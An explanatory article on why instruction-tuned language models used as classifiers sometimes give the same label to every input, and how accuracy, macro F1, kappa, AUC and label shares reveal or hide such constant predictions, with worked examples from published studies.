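# Prompt sensitivity and constant predictions when instruction-tuned language models are used as classifiers

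## How a language model is made to classify, and what a constant prediction is

Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed set of categories, such as film reviews into positive and negative, or news stories into world, sports, business and technology. Until about 2020, the usual method was to train a model on thousands of labelled texts for each new task. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can classify texts without that training. The user describes the categories in ordinary words, adds the text, and takes the category from the model's reply.

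A language model used as a classifier sometimes fails by making a constant prediction, meaning it gives the same label to every or nearly every input, regardless of content. Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answers or scores when someone rewords or reformats the prompt without changing the task. Constant prediction is an extreme case because a small change of wording or a few added examples can start or stop it.

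### From next word to label

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To make the model classify, a prompt ends where the name of a category could follow. In a minimal example from *ZeroGen* (2022), the input is the review "A deep and meaningful film.", the prompt adds "The sentiment of the movie review is", and the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word serve as scores for the two classes.

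Words that name a class in this way are called label words. The experimenter chooses them. For example, *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) uses "good" and "bad" for the same two classes and maps the predicted word back to a class.

A fuller prompt has up to five parts: an instruction, a list of the permitted label words, some examples, the input, and an answer slot for the label word. Researchers often leave parts out. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts for film reviews with ten instruction prompts. A minimal prompt is the review followed by a phrase such as "All in all, the film was", with no hint that the answer should be "positive" or "negative". An instruction prompt names the task, lists the two labels and ends with "Sentiment:".

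Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, prompted models with examples and no instruction. An example is an input with its label, placed in the prompt to show the task (papers also say "demonstration" or "shot"). In their prompts, each review sentence has "Answer: positive" or "Answer: negative" on the next line, except the last, which has only "Answer:". An earlier version of the template had a space after the final colon, and removing it changed which label the models favoured.

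Prompting a model without examples is called zero-shot, and prompting it with a few examples is called few-shot. Both terms spread with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues typically put 10 to 100 examples in the prompt, as many as would fit, and did not change the model's weights. GPT-3 came close to specially trained systems on some tasks and beat them on a few, so a researcher could now test one model on dozens of classification tasks by writing a prompt for each. According to Pecher and colleagues, many later studies of prompt sensitivity adopted GPT-3's sparse prompt style.

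GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow instructions, and most people who use a chatbot are using one. The difference matters for classification because a base model, given a film review and a minimal prompt, may go on describing the film instead of answering.

### Two ways of reading the answer

An evaluator can read the label from the model's probabilities or from the text it writes.

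Probability scoring stops at the answer slot and compares the label words there. For two labels the comparison comes down to one number, the label log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds}(x) = \log \frac{P(\text{positive} \mid x)}{P(\text{negative} \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the whole prompt with its input. The prediction is "positive" above zero and "negative" below it. If a label has several tokens, the evaluator adds up their log probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Every extra token can only lower the sum, so long labels tend to score lower. Brown and colleagues therefore compared the average per token on most tasks. However, *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) points out, for biomedical labels of three to five tokens, that averaged scores are a rule of thumb, while summed scores give the model's actual distribution over the candidate labels.

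Probability scoring needs access to the probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) makes the usual compromise of using probability scoring for models with public weights and generated text for the rest. Probability scoring also ignores every word that is not a label. If "positive" has a probability of 0.03 and "negative" 0.01, the log-odds are about 1.1. They are the same with probabilities of 0.00003 and 0.00001, even though the model would then almost never write either label. Low label probabilities are not rare. For the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B under minimal prompts, Pecher and colleagues measured average probabilities of about 1.9 percent for "positive" and 0.6 percent for "negative", which left 97.5 percent for words that were not labels.

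In text scoring, the model writes an answer and a program searches it for a label. Pecher and colleagues accepted an answer if it contained exactly one label word, and otherwise recorded no label. When the program cannot extract a valid label, the output is called a parse failure. Text scoring works with any model, but the program has to be able to recognise the answer. It doesn't measure how close the decision was, and a simple word search doesn't take context into account, so it counts "not positive" as "positive".

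The choice between probability scoring and text scoring can greatly change the measured accuracy. On the same film reviews and minimal prompts, base LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 69.2 percent accuracy under probability scoring and 4.1 percent under text scoring. With instruction prompts, the figures were 85.4 and 72.7 percent.

Probability scoring made sense for base models, whose free text was often impossible to interpret, as *Look at the Text* (2024) explains. For instruction-tuned models, *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresent the answer the model goes on to write, and warned especially about questions that a model is likely to refuse. Which method gives the higher score varies among newer models. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) scored multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity both ways. Gemma-4 scored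 86.6 percent by probabilities and 45.7 percent by text, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2 and 85.9 percent respectively.

The two readings agree much better when the prompt includes examples that show the model what an answer looks like. Guo and Yuan compared them in 1,502 settings, nearly all with examples, and in 88 percent of these the two readings' shares of "positive" answers differed by less than ten percentage points. In 47 of 50 settings without examples, at least 98 percent of the outputs contained neither label, which left text scoring with almost nothing to score.

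### Ten film reviews

Suppose an evaluator has ten film reviews, five favourable and five hostile. The prompt is "Decide whether this review is positive or negative", followed by the review and "Sentiment:". The model returns a mix of labels, and nine are correct. A colleague then slightly rewords the instruction to "Say whether this review is positive or negative" and ends the prompt with "This review is". The model now answers "positive" for all ten reviews. The table compares these two outcomes with three others that an evaluator might confuse with them.

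| Outcome | Five favourable reviews | Five hostile reviews | "Positive" among labels given | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 5 positive | 1 positive, 4 negative | 60% | 9 |
| Reworded prompt: constant prediction | 5 positive | 5 positive | 100% | 5 |
| Random guessing | 3 positive, 2 negative | 3 positive, 2 negative | 60% | 5 |
| Mild lean towards "positive" | 5 positive | 2 positive, 3 negative | 70% | 8 |
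| Failure to answer | 1 positive, 4 without a label | 1 negative, 4 without a label | 50% | 2 |

The percentage column is the predicted-label share, the fraction of all predictions that fall on a given label. It separates the constant prediction from random guessing, which the number of correct answers cannot do: both score five out of ten. (Macro F1, a score that gives every class equal weight, does better than plain accuracy at this.)

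A mild lean toward one label is different from a constant prediction, because the labels still depend on the reviews. The boundary between the two is a matter of convention. Guo and Yuan, who call the failure "label collapse", use test sets in which both classes are equally common. Their term "hard collapse" means that, in every condition they tried for a given model and pair of label words, one label makes up at least 95 percent of the outputs and accuracy is at most 55 percent. Plain collapse requires a share of at least 80 percent and accuracy of at most 60 percent. They use "drift" for cases where the share is at least 15 points away from an even split but accuracy is still at least 70 percent. Moving any one of these boundaries by five points reclassified at most 7 percent of their conditions.

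Failing to answer, by contrast, usually produces a score well below chance. Berriche and colleagues found a clear example in CyberMetric, a set of four-option questions whose prompt specifies the reply format "ANSWER: X". The cybersecurity model Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490 of 500 questions. The scoring program counted every blank as wrong, so the model scored 1 percent, compared with about 25 percent for random guessing.

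The scoring method can also make one failure look like another. Probability scoring always produces a label, even for a model that would have refused in a written answer. On another benchmark, the model Primus-Merged often repeated the list of options before saying anything else. The scoring program took the first option letter in the output, so it recorded each repeated list as the answer "A", which produced a constant prediction that came from the scoring.

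A rewording could produce ten identical labels by shifting the log-odds of every review. Suppose that under the original prompt they run from −2 for the most hostile review to +2 for the warmest, and that the new wording adds 3 to each, so that they run from +1 to +5. Every review is now labeled "positive", yet the warm ones still score higher than the hostile ones. A preference for one label word that does not depend on the input, like the added 3, is label bias. Calibration, in the sense used in this field, estimates that bias and subtracts it. But the new wording might instead have left all ten reviews at +1, and then subtraction would not recover the differences between them. An evaluator who sees only the labels cannot distinguish the two cases.

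### What an evaluator may wrongly conclude

A model can score at chance because it gives the same answer to every input. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent with 32 examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings, none of which did well, and took the result as a sign that GPT-3 was weak at comparing two sentences. They may have been right, but a model that answered "yes" to every pair would also score about 50 percent, and the accuracy figure cannot rule that out.

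Results on film reviews show how wrong such an inference can be. Guo and Yuan found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy stayed between 48 and 52 percent when it was given balanced examples in alternating order. With eight examples, it labeled 91 percent of the reviews positive. Pecher and colleagues tested its close successor, the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, on the same collection of reviews with different prompts and four examples, and measured 95.1 percent accuracy using probability scoring. This is not a controlled comparison, because both the models and the prompts differ, but the earlier model could very likely tell positive reviews from negative ones. The problem is more likely to be elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance by prompting or other means.

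Researchers disagree about what causes constant predictions. Some think the model prefers certain label words from the start, and Guo and Yuan could often measure this preference before the prompt contained any examples. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, argues that the model treats the labels in the examples as the full list of permitted answers. In six base models, Liu found that eight examples with the same label pushed accuracy on inputs of the other class to 12 percent or less. Pecher and colleagues blame vague instructions and unsuitable scoring, and think the model has the information it needs but fails when it produces an answer.

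An experimenter can test these views against each other by changing one thing at a time. If the model's preference for certain words is the cause, the failure should appear even with no examples in the prompt, and it should change when only the label words change. If the failure depends on which labels the examples carry and in what order, that would suggest the examples are the cause. If it goes away once the prompt names the task and its labels, the instructions were the cause, and if it goes away when the evaluator reads the same model's answers by the other method, the cause was the scoring.

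## How accuracy, macro F1 and chance baselines reveal a constant prediction

Readers often have to recognise constant predictions from a published table that gives one score per model and none of the labels. Accuracy, the fraction of inputs with the right label, is the most common score, but it is a poor guide because a constant prediction can score the same as random guessing, as when both got five of the ten film reviews right. Macro F1 can distinguish them because it falls when a model ignores a class, and an evaluator can calculate in advance how far it should fall.

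### Precision, recall and F1

The calculation starts with each class separately. For the class "positive", a true positive (TP) is a favourable review that the model labels "positive". A false positive (FP) is a hostile review with that label, and a false negative (FN) is a favourable review with any other label or none. Three scores follow from the counts:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

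Precision is the fraction of the model's "positive" labels that are correct. Recall is the fraction of favourable reviews that the model labels "positive". F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller of the two, so a model cannot get a high F1 through recall alone.

Under the original prompt, the model gave six "positive" labels, five of them right, and missed no favourable review. Precision is therefore 0.833, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.909. F1 for "negative", calculated the same way, is 0.889. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.899, which is close to the accuracy of 0.9. The gap between macro F1 and accuracy grows when a model handles one class much worse than another. For that reason, *Revisiting Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering* (2023), which sorts texts into negative, neutral and positive, uses macro F1 as its main score.

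### The score of a constant prediction

Suppose there are *K* classes, and a model gives every input the same label. Let *p* be the share of inputs that really belong to that class. The model finds all of them, so recall is 1. A fraction *p* of its labels are right, so precision is *p*, and F1 for this class is 2*p*/(1+*p*). Each of the other classes has no true positives and an F1 of zero. Averaging over all *K* classes gives

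$$\text{accuracy} = p \qquad\qquad \text{macro } F_1 = \frac{2p}{K(1+p)}$$

When all classes are equally common, *p* is 1/*K* and a constant prediction has a macro F1 of 2/(*K*(*K*+1)), which is 0.333 for two classes, 0.10 for four and 0.022 for nine. Guessing each class with equal probability gives a macro F1 of about 1/*K* on the same data, or 0.5, 0.25 and 0.111. As the number of classes grows, the constant prediction's macro F1 becomes a smaller fraction of the score from guessing.

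Since 2*p*/(1+*p*) is never more than 1, the formula also limits a constant prediction's macro F1 to 1/*K*, however uneven the classes are. Even without the class sizes, a reader can therefore tell that a two-class model with a macro F1 of 0.55 is using both labels.

A few exceptions to the constant label change macro F1 only modestly. If a model labels 95 reviews "positive" in a balanced set of 100, the score lies between 0.31 and 0.44, depending on how many of the five "negative" labels are right.

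If the model never predicts a label, that label's precision is zero divided by zero. The second form of the F1 formula avoids this division and gives an F1 of zero. But a program that skipped such labels would average over "positive" alone and report a macro F1 of 0.667 for a constant prediction on balanced data.

### Two formulas for macro F1, and what guessing scores

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, pointed out that researchers use the name "macro F1" for two different formulas. One averages the class F1 scores, as above. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) uses the second definition. The two scores can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently.

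The macro F1 formulas agree for a constant prediction. Average precision is *p*/*K* and average recall is 1/*K*, so their harmonic mean is again 2*p*/(*K*(1+*p*)). A reader can therefore check a suspicious score against the constant baseline without knowing which formula the paper used.

The choice does matter for random guessing. Suppose a model guesses a label with probability *q*, regardless of the input, and a share *π* of the inputs belongs to that class. On a large test set, the precision for that class is *π*, the recall is *q*, and the F1 is 2*πq*/(*π*+*q*). The table applies these formulas to a balanced test set and to one where 90% of inputs belong to the same class.

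| How the model picks labels | Class sizes | Accuracy | Macro F1 (average of class F1 scores) | Macro F1 (from average precision and recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "positive" | 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Coin toss | 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Always the common label | 90/10 | 0.90 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| Always the rare label | 90/10 | 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Coin toss | 90/10 | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.500 |
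| Common label nine times in ten, at random | 90/10 | 0.82 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

On the uneven test set, always giving the common label yields a macro F1 of 0.474. That is higher than a coin toss scores under the first formula, but lower than the score from guessing in proportion to the class sizes. "Above chance" therefore means little unless a paper specifies the kind of guessing. With two classes and the first formula, the constant prediction scores higher than the coin toss when the common class makes up more than about 81 percent of the inputs.

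The second formula gives 1/*K* for any guessing that uses all the labels, whatever the class sizes. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) calls such a metric "strictly chance corrected", which the first formula is not. The constant prediction scores below 1/*K* only because the unused labels are assigned zero precision.

### F1 scores that reward or hide a constant prediction

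Many papers on yes-or-no tasks report F1 for the "yes" class alone. On balanced data, a model that always predicts "yes" then scores 0.667, while a coin toss scores 0.5. If 90 percent of the right answers are "yes", the constant prediction scores 0.947. For a model that ignores the input, F1 for "yes" is 2*πq*/(*π*+*q*), where *π* is the share of right answers that are "yes" and *q* is the share of predictions that are "yes". This grows with *q*, so always predicting "yes" gives the highest score possible without reading the input, and always predicting "no" gives zero. A reader who sees only this score could take the model that always predicts "yes" for a decent classifier and the one that always predicts "no" for a broken one.

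Micro F1 is the F1 score computed from the total true positives, false positives and false negatives across all classes. If each input has exactly one correct label and the model predicts exactly one label for it, each mistake is a false positive for the predicted class and a false negative for the correct class. Micro precision, micro recall and micro F1 then all equal accuracy, so reporting micro F1 alongside accuracy adds no information.

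Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to class size. If a model always predicts a class with share *p*, its weighted F1 is 2*p*²/(1+*p*). On the 90/10 test set, always predicting the common label scores 0.853, which makes the model look nearly as good as its accuracy of 0.9 does.

### Balanced accuracy, kappa, Matthews correlation and AUC

Balanced accuracy, the average of the class recalls, is one of several other scores that correct for uneven classes. With *K* classes, a constant prediction has a recall of 1 for the class it predicts and 0 for the rest, so its balanced accuracy is 1/*K*, the same as random guessing scores on average.

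Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement between predicted and true labels, *p*ₒ, with the agreement *p*ₑ that would arise if the two were unrelated:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

To find *p*ₑ, the agreement expected by chance, an evaluator multiplies each label's share of the predictions by its share of the true labels and adds the products. For a constant prediction, *p*ₑ and the observed agreement *p*ₒ both equal *p*, the predicted label's share of the true labels, so kappa is zero. Random guessing also gives a kappa of about zero, though it varies somewhat on a small test set.

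The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between predicted and true labels when both are written as 0 and 1. When a model predicts the same label for every example, the coefficient is zero divided by zero, which programs usually report as 0. Random guessing also scores 0 on average.

All three scores show that the 90 percent accuracy on the uneven test set does not reflect an ability to classify. They cannot show whether the model guessed at random or gave the same answer every time, because both get the same value. On balanced data, macro F1 is better at telling the two apart.

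With two classes, AUC (the area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen favourable review gets a higher score than a randomly chosen hostile one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold between labels. The rewording that made every label "positive" by adding 3 to all the log-odds would therefore not have changed AUC. An evaluator who computes AUC from log-odds could get a high value and miss the constant prediction completely. Computing AUC from the final labels instead would give 0.5, because every pair of reviews would be a tie.

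### Where macro F1 falls short

Macro F1 can give two different failures the same score. For the ten film reviews, the original prompt scores 0.899, the mild lean towards "positive" 0.792 and random guessing 0.495. The constant prediction and the failure to answer both score 0.333. In the failure to answer, the model labelled only two reviews, one from each class, and got both right. Each class therefore has one true positive, no false positives and four false negatives, which gives an F1 of 0.333. Accuracy does separate the two failures, at 0.5 for the constant prediction and 0.2 for the failure to answer.

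Parse failures can also distort the calculation of the scores. Pecher and colleagues record each one as −1, which doesn't distort the accuracies they report. But a program that treated −1 as a third class would lower the macro F1 of the failure to answer from 0.333 to 0.222, only because it would average over three classes instead of two.

A model can also miss one class entirely while still distinguishing between the others. In *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction*, Zhao, Voinea and Mabesoone (2026) asked models to predict how active short protein fragments are against cancer cells. The labels were inactive, moderately active and very active, and the last was rare. On the lung cancer data, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemma-4 31B and two other models identified none of the very active fragments. The macro F1 scores for this task still ranged from 0.351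 to 0.540, above the 0.333 maximum for a constant prediction with three classes. A model with zero recall on one of three classes can reach a macro F1 of 0.667. Zhao and colleagues note that the overall score only partly reflects these failures, which are visible in the recall they also report for each class.

The direct way to check for a constant prediction is to count how often the model predicts each label, which doesn't require the correct answers. The evaluator should compute these shares separately for each prompt and list parse failures as their own category. If one prompt makes the model say "positive" every time and another makes it say "negative" every time, pooling the results gives each label a 50 percent share and hides both constant predictions.

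A high share of predictions in one class needs to be compared with that class's actual share of the test set. If 95 percent of the inputs belong to one class, a perfect classifier also puts 95 percent of its predictions there. A confusion matrix, the table of true against predicted labels, can distinguish a good classifier from a constant prediction, because a constant prediction fills only one column while a good classifier also gets the rare inputs right.

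Published papers often leave out both the shares and the confusion matrix. Readers then have to infer the model's predictions from its scores, and three published cases show how much they can infer this way.

### The same accuracy under every prompt

Pecher and colleagues report each accuracy as an average over ten prompts, with a standard deviation. In one experiment, they tried to stabilize the base version of LLaMA-3.2-3B by adding a long run of placeholder tokens for unknown words to the end of each prompt. With the ten minimal prompts, accuracy under probability scoring on SST-2, a collection of film reviews, was then 50.92 percent with a standard deviation of zero. The ten instruction prompts gave the same result.

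The model most likely answered "positive" to every review under all twenty prompts. This is an inference, because the paper does not publish the predicted labels. The paper says only that it used the provided test or validation sets, without specifying which one it used for SST-2. The reported accuracy fits the validation set, which is usually described as having 872 sentences, 444 of them positive, since 444/872 is 50.92 percent. Random guessing fits badly, because its accuracy on 872 sentences would vary across prompts with a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points.

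In the same table, the instruction-tuned LLaMA-2-13B, with tags in the prompt to mark which part came from the user, scored 49.08 percent under the minimal prompts, again with zero deviation. This accuracy and the first model's add up to 100 percent, as they would if one model always said "positive" and the other always said "negative" about the same sentences. The average label probabilities under minimal prompts also favour "positive" for the first model (0.126 percent, against 0.026 for "negative") and "negative" for the second (1.015 percent, against 0.992 for "positive").

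The tagged LLaMA-2 also had zero deviation on two tasks with four labels, with an accuracy of 22.2 percent on exam questions and 24.65 percent on news topics. Each accuracy was the same for minimal and instruction prompts, and both are near the 25 percent that always predicting one label would give on balanced data.

Zero deviation could also occur if the added tokens outweighed the wording of the prompt, so that the model returned the same mixture of labels each time. But then it would be a coincidence that the accuracy equals the share of positive reviews and that the two models' scores add up to 100. Macro F1 would have made the inference much firmer, because a model that always predicts "positive" would score 0.337, against about 0.5 for a coin toss. Pecher and colleagues correctly describe the placeholder method as a source of degraded performance, but accuracy alone does not show that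 the model has probably stopped responding to the reviews.

### A judge that does worse than a constant judge

In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) tested the language model GLM-4.7-flash as a judge of other models' outputs. Three models each responded to 18 prompts. For many of these prompts, the right response depended on whether a piece of text was a command or only a quotation of one. Reynolds labelled the 54 outputs by hand and compared these labels with the judge's.

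On safety risk, the judge agreed with Reynolds on 72.2 percent of the 54 outputs. A judge that always answered "no risk" would have agreed on 79.6 percent, because Reynolds found no risk in 43 of them. The judge did not match Reynolds's risk label on any of the other 11.

This judge was not making a constant prediction, although its results look similar to one. A constant "no risk" would have agreed with Reynolds 43 times, and the judge agreed 39 times. All 39 agreements were on outputs without risk, so it must have given the other four outputs without risk a different label. Its kappa was also 0.14, where a constant judge gets zero. The rounded figures imply that it also gave at least four of the 11 risky outputs a label other than "no risk", though not the one Reynolds chose. It may have detected a problem in these outputs but misjudged how serious it was. Either way, it was of little use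 for finding risky outputs.

A model can match the accuracy of a constant baseline without making a constant prediction. In Reynolds's results on task success, the labels were success, partial success and failure, and a judge that always chose the most common label would have scored 66.7 percent. GLM-4.7-flash also scored 66.7 percent, but it used the label "partial" seven times and had a kappa of 0.26.

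Mistral-Small-24B, a different judge, beat the baseline with 77.8 percent accuracy but never used the label "partial". It agreed with Reynolds on 42 of the 43 outputs that were clear successes or failures, and missed all 11 partial successes. It had the highest accuracy of any judge in the study, partly because it didn't separate partial successes from the rest, a distinction necessary for the evaluation.

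### Scores below the most common class

*OP-FED* (Kanganis and Keith, 2025) tested four models on sentences from meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. One task asked whether a reader needs more context than the sentence itself to determine the speaker's stance on tighter monetary policy. Human annotators had needed more context for 138 of 162 sentences, so always answering "yes" would score 85 percent. GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 28 or 29 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 15 percent. Every output contained a valid label, so parse failures cannot explain the low scores.

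A model that always answered "no" would get DeepSeek's figure, since 24 of 162 is 14.8 percent. A constant prediction is therefore plausible, but the published scores are not enough to establish it. Kanganis and Keith report micro F1 for this task, which equals the accuracy and so adds no information.

Even macro F1 might not have shown whether the predictions were constant. Suppose a model said "yes" to all 24 sentences that needed no more context and to 24 of the 138 that did. It would have 24 right answers and a macro F1 of 0.129, the same as a model that always said "no". The share of each predicted label would distinguish them, because the first model says "no" to 70 percent of the sentences and the second says it to all of them.

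A similar task asked whether a reader needs more context to tell if a sentence is about monetary policy. Of 242 sentences, 143 needed more context and 99 did not, so the constant baselines are 59 and 41 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 24 percent, GPT-5 28 percent and GPT-5 nano 33 percent. Scores this far below both baselines are evidence against a constant prediction. Guessing that ignores the sentences would average between 41 and 59 percent, so the three models' answers must depend on the sentences, mostly in the wrong direction. Reversing every answer from Claude Opus 4.1 would give an accuracy of 76 percent. Perhaps the annotators' criteria for needing more context differed from those the models applied.

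The task of naming the stance itself had three labels. DeepSeek's accuracy was 29 percent, so it got about one fewer sentence right than it would have by labelling all 159 as support for tightening. Kanganis and Keith also report a weighted F1 of 0.31 for DeepSeek on this task. Always predicting support for tightening would give a weighted F1 of 0.135, so DeepSeek was using other labels as well.

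### How far chance can move a score

All these baselines are averages over many repetitions, and a real test set gives one result. If a model guesses on *n* independent inputs and is right with probability *a*, its accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

About 95 percent of results fall within two standard errors of *a*. For a coin toss on ten reviews, that range runs from below 20 to above 80 percent, which is too wide to be useful.

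Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which one experienced researchers had preferred. With 92 pairs, the standard error for guessing is 5.2 percentage points, so guessing would usually score roughly 40 to 60 percent. The 19 models scored between 41 and 60 percent, against an estimated 77 percent for human experts. Baig and colleagues place the best model, Fable 5, narrowly above the range of chance and all the others within it. With 19 models, one result at the upper edge is not very surprising. The models fall well short of the experts, but the ranking among them is mostly noise.

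The real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, because the pairs are not independent. They draw on only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs. Reynolds had the same problem, with 54 outputs from only 18 prompts, and resampled whole prompts to estimate the uncertainty. The kappa for safety risk was 0.14, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.33. That interval includes zero, the kappa of a constant judge, although this judge's labels did vary.

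Macro F1 has no simple formula for its standard error, so evaluators usually estimate the error by resampling. Zhao and colleagues redrew their test sets 2,000 times and found no significant gap between the best and second-best models in any of their five tasks.

A model that always chooses the first proposal in a pair is also making a constant prediction, and its accuracy would be about 50 percent on pairs in random order. Baig and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the two probabilities so that a fixed preference for one position would cancel out. Swapping the order changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, which accuracy alone would not have revealed.

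The share of predictions given to each label can often reveal a constant prediction with far fewer inputs than accuracy requires. A model that chose between two labels at random, with equal probability, would give ten reviews the same label only once in 512 attempts, so ten identical labels are strong evidence against that kind of guessing. They are much weaker evidence against a model that guesses the common label nine times in ten, because it would produce ten identical labels in about a third of attempts. Distinguishing that model from a constant one at the same 1-in-512 level takes about 60 inputs.

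## The view that the model prefers certain label words

On this view, a model leans towards one label word before it reads the input, and the input supplies too little evidence to overcome the lean. For two labels, the log-odds then have two parts:

$$\text{log-odds}(x) = b + e(x)$$

Here *b* is the label bias and *e*(*x*) is the evidence that the model draws from input *x*. If *b* favours "positive", the model predicts "positive" for every review whenever *b* is larger than the strongest evidence for "negative" in any of them. A bias of 3 had this effect on the ten film reviews, but 0.5 would be enough for a model whose evidence never exceeded 0.4.

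### Three biases in GPT-3

The idea goes back to Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021). *Calibrate Before Use* traced the instability of GPT-3's accuracy to three biases. Reordering four SST-2 examples in the prompt moved the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version between 54.3 and 93.4 percent.

Majority-label bias is a preference for the label that most of the prompt's examples have. With only one example, GPT-3 often repeated that example's label, so accuracy frequently fell when the prompt went from no examples to one. Recency bias is a preference for labels near the end of the prompt. It could outweigh majority-label bias. When a prompt with mostly positive examples ended in a negative one, nearly 90 percent of the predictions were negative. Common-token bias is a preference for words that are frequent in the model's training text. On DBPedia, a collection of encyclopaedia entries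 with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". When the prompt had no examples, the correlation between a topic name's frequency on the web and the rate at which GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67.

Only common-token bias comes from the label word itself, since the other two depend on the examples. But Zhao and colleagues found that all three usually have the same effect, a simple shift in the model's output. With one prompt, GPT-3 labelled too many reviews "positive" at the usual threshold of 0.5, but it would have been 94 percent accurate at a threshold of 0.68. That difference in threshold is a bias of only about 0.75 in log-odds, so a fairly small bias had obscured how well the model could classify the reviews.

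### Competition from other words

A label word can also lose to another label because the model gives much of its probability to a different wording of the same idea. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a whirlpool bath, a puddle and two kinds of cup. A language model may well give most of its probability to "bathtub", a sensible answer that is not on the list. "Puddle" can then score higher than "whirlpool bath" because it is more common.

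Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when such competition can change a prediction. If the two leading answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other wordings, and adding all of it to the second answer would not change the prediction. When prompts gave instruction-tuned models the answer choices and two examples, competition could have changed at most 5 percent of predictions. It could change far more under minimal prompts like those of Pecher and colleagues, where nearly all the probability went to words other than the answer choices.

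Two recent results fit this division only partly. In *The Silent Vote*, Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026) restricted models to the label words and then added back the scores of related words, which raised macro F1 on emotion and toxicity tasks. In *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025) also added the probabilities of synonyms, using prompts that listed the labels. Macro F1 changed by less than 0.03 in every case, because the models already gave the listed words high probability.

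Word frequency and competition do not fully determine which label a model prefers. Holtzman and colleagues also had GPT-3 choose answers without seeing the question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two sizes of GPT-3 scored 62.2 percent and two others scored 37.8 percent. Since the scores add up to 100, two sizes must have preferred "yes" and the other two "no", although all four had learned from the same mix of text.

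### A lean that comes from the subject matter

*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) sorts label biases into three types, one of them new. Vanilla-label bias is a preference for a label word regardless of context, and includes common-token bias. Context-label bias comes from the prompt, including its template and the choice and order of its examples. Domain-label bias, the new type, comes from the kind of text in the task.

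One test for domain-label bias replaces the input with random words. Given random English words, the base model GPT-J had no preference between "hate" and "neutral". Given random words from a collection of tweets for hate speech detection, it assigned a probability of 0.95 to "hate" and 0.05 to "neutral", a log-odds of 2.9, even though the text had no meaning. Tweets in such a collection share vocabulary associated with "hate" even when they aren't hateful, so the bias affects nearly all of them. It has the same effect on predictions as a preference that exists before the model reads anything, though strictly it depends on the words in the input.

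Of the 24 datasets tested, GPT-J rarely beat random guessing on those with a large domain-label bias. More examples did not help. On three tweet tasks, its average macro F1 was 0.560 with no examples, 0.508 with eight and 0.537 with sixteen. Larger versions of GPT-3 were not reliably better than smaller ones on tasks with a large bias.

### Twenty pairs of label words

Guo and Yuan provide the most direct evidence for this view, because they changed the label words and kept the rest of the prompt fixed. They tested five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Two of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base, generate text from left to right. The other three, LLaDA-Base, LLaDA-Instruct (its chat-tuned version) and iLLaDA-Base, are diffusion language models, which start from a blank answer and fill it in over several steps.

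The 20 pairs of label words ranged from "positive" and "negative" to "circle" and "square". For ten of them, Guo and Yuan reused the same film reviews and changed only the labels, so a favourable review was labelled "kind" or "rich" and a hostile one "cruel" or "poor". They put the examples in four orders: alternating between the labels, grouped by label, in blocks of up to three, and shuffled. When the number of examples was even, both labels were equally common. They tested each combination of model, word pair, order and number of examples on 200 inputs.

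They graded the results with the earlier thresholds for hard collapse, collapse and drift. A condition counted as healthy if the predicted-label share was less than 15 points from an even split and accuracy was at least 85 percent. The table gives the share of answers that used the first word of the pair, with eight examples in alternating order. An ideal classifier would use the first word about 50 percent of the time in every condition.

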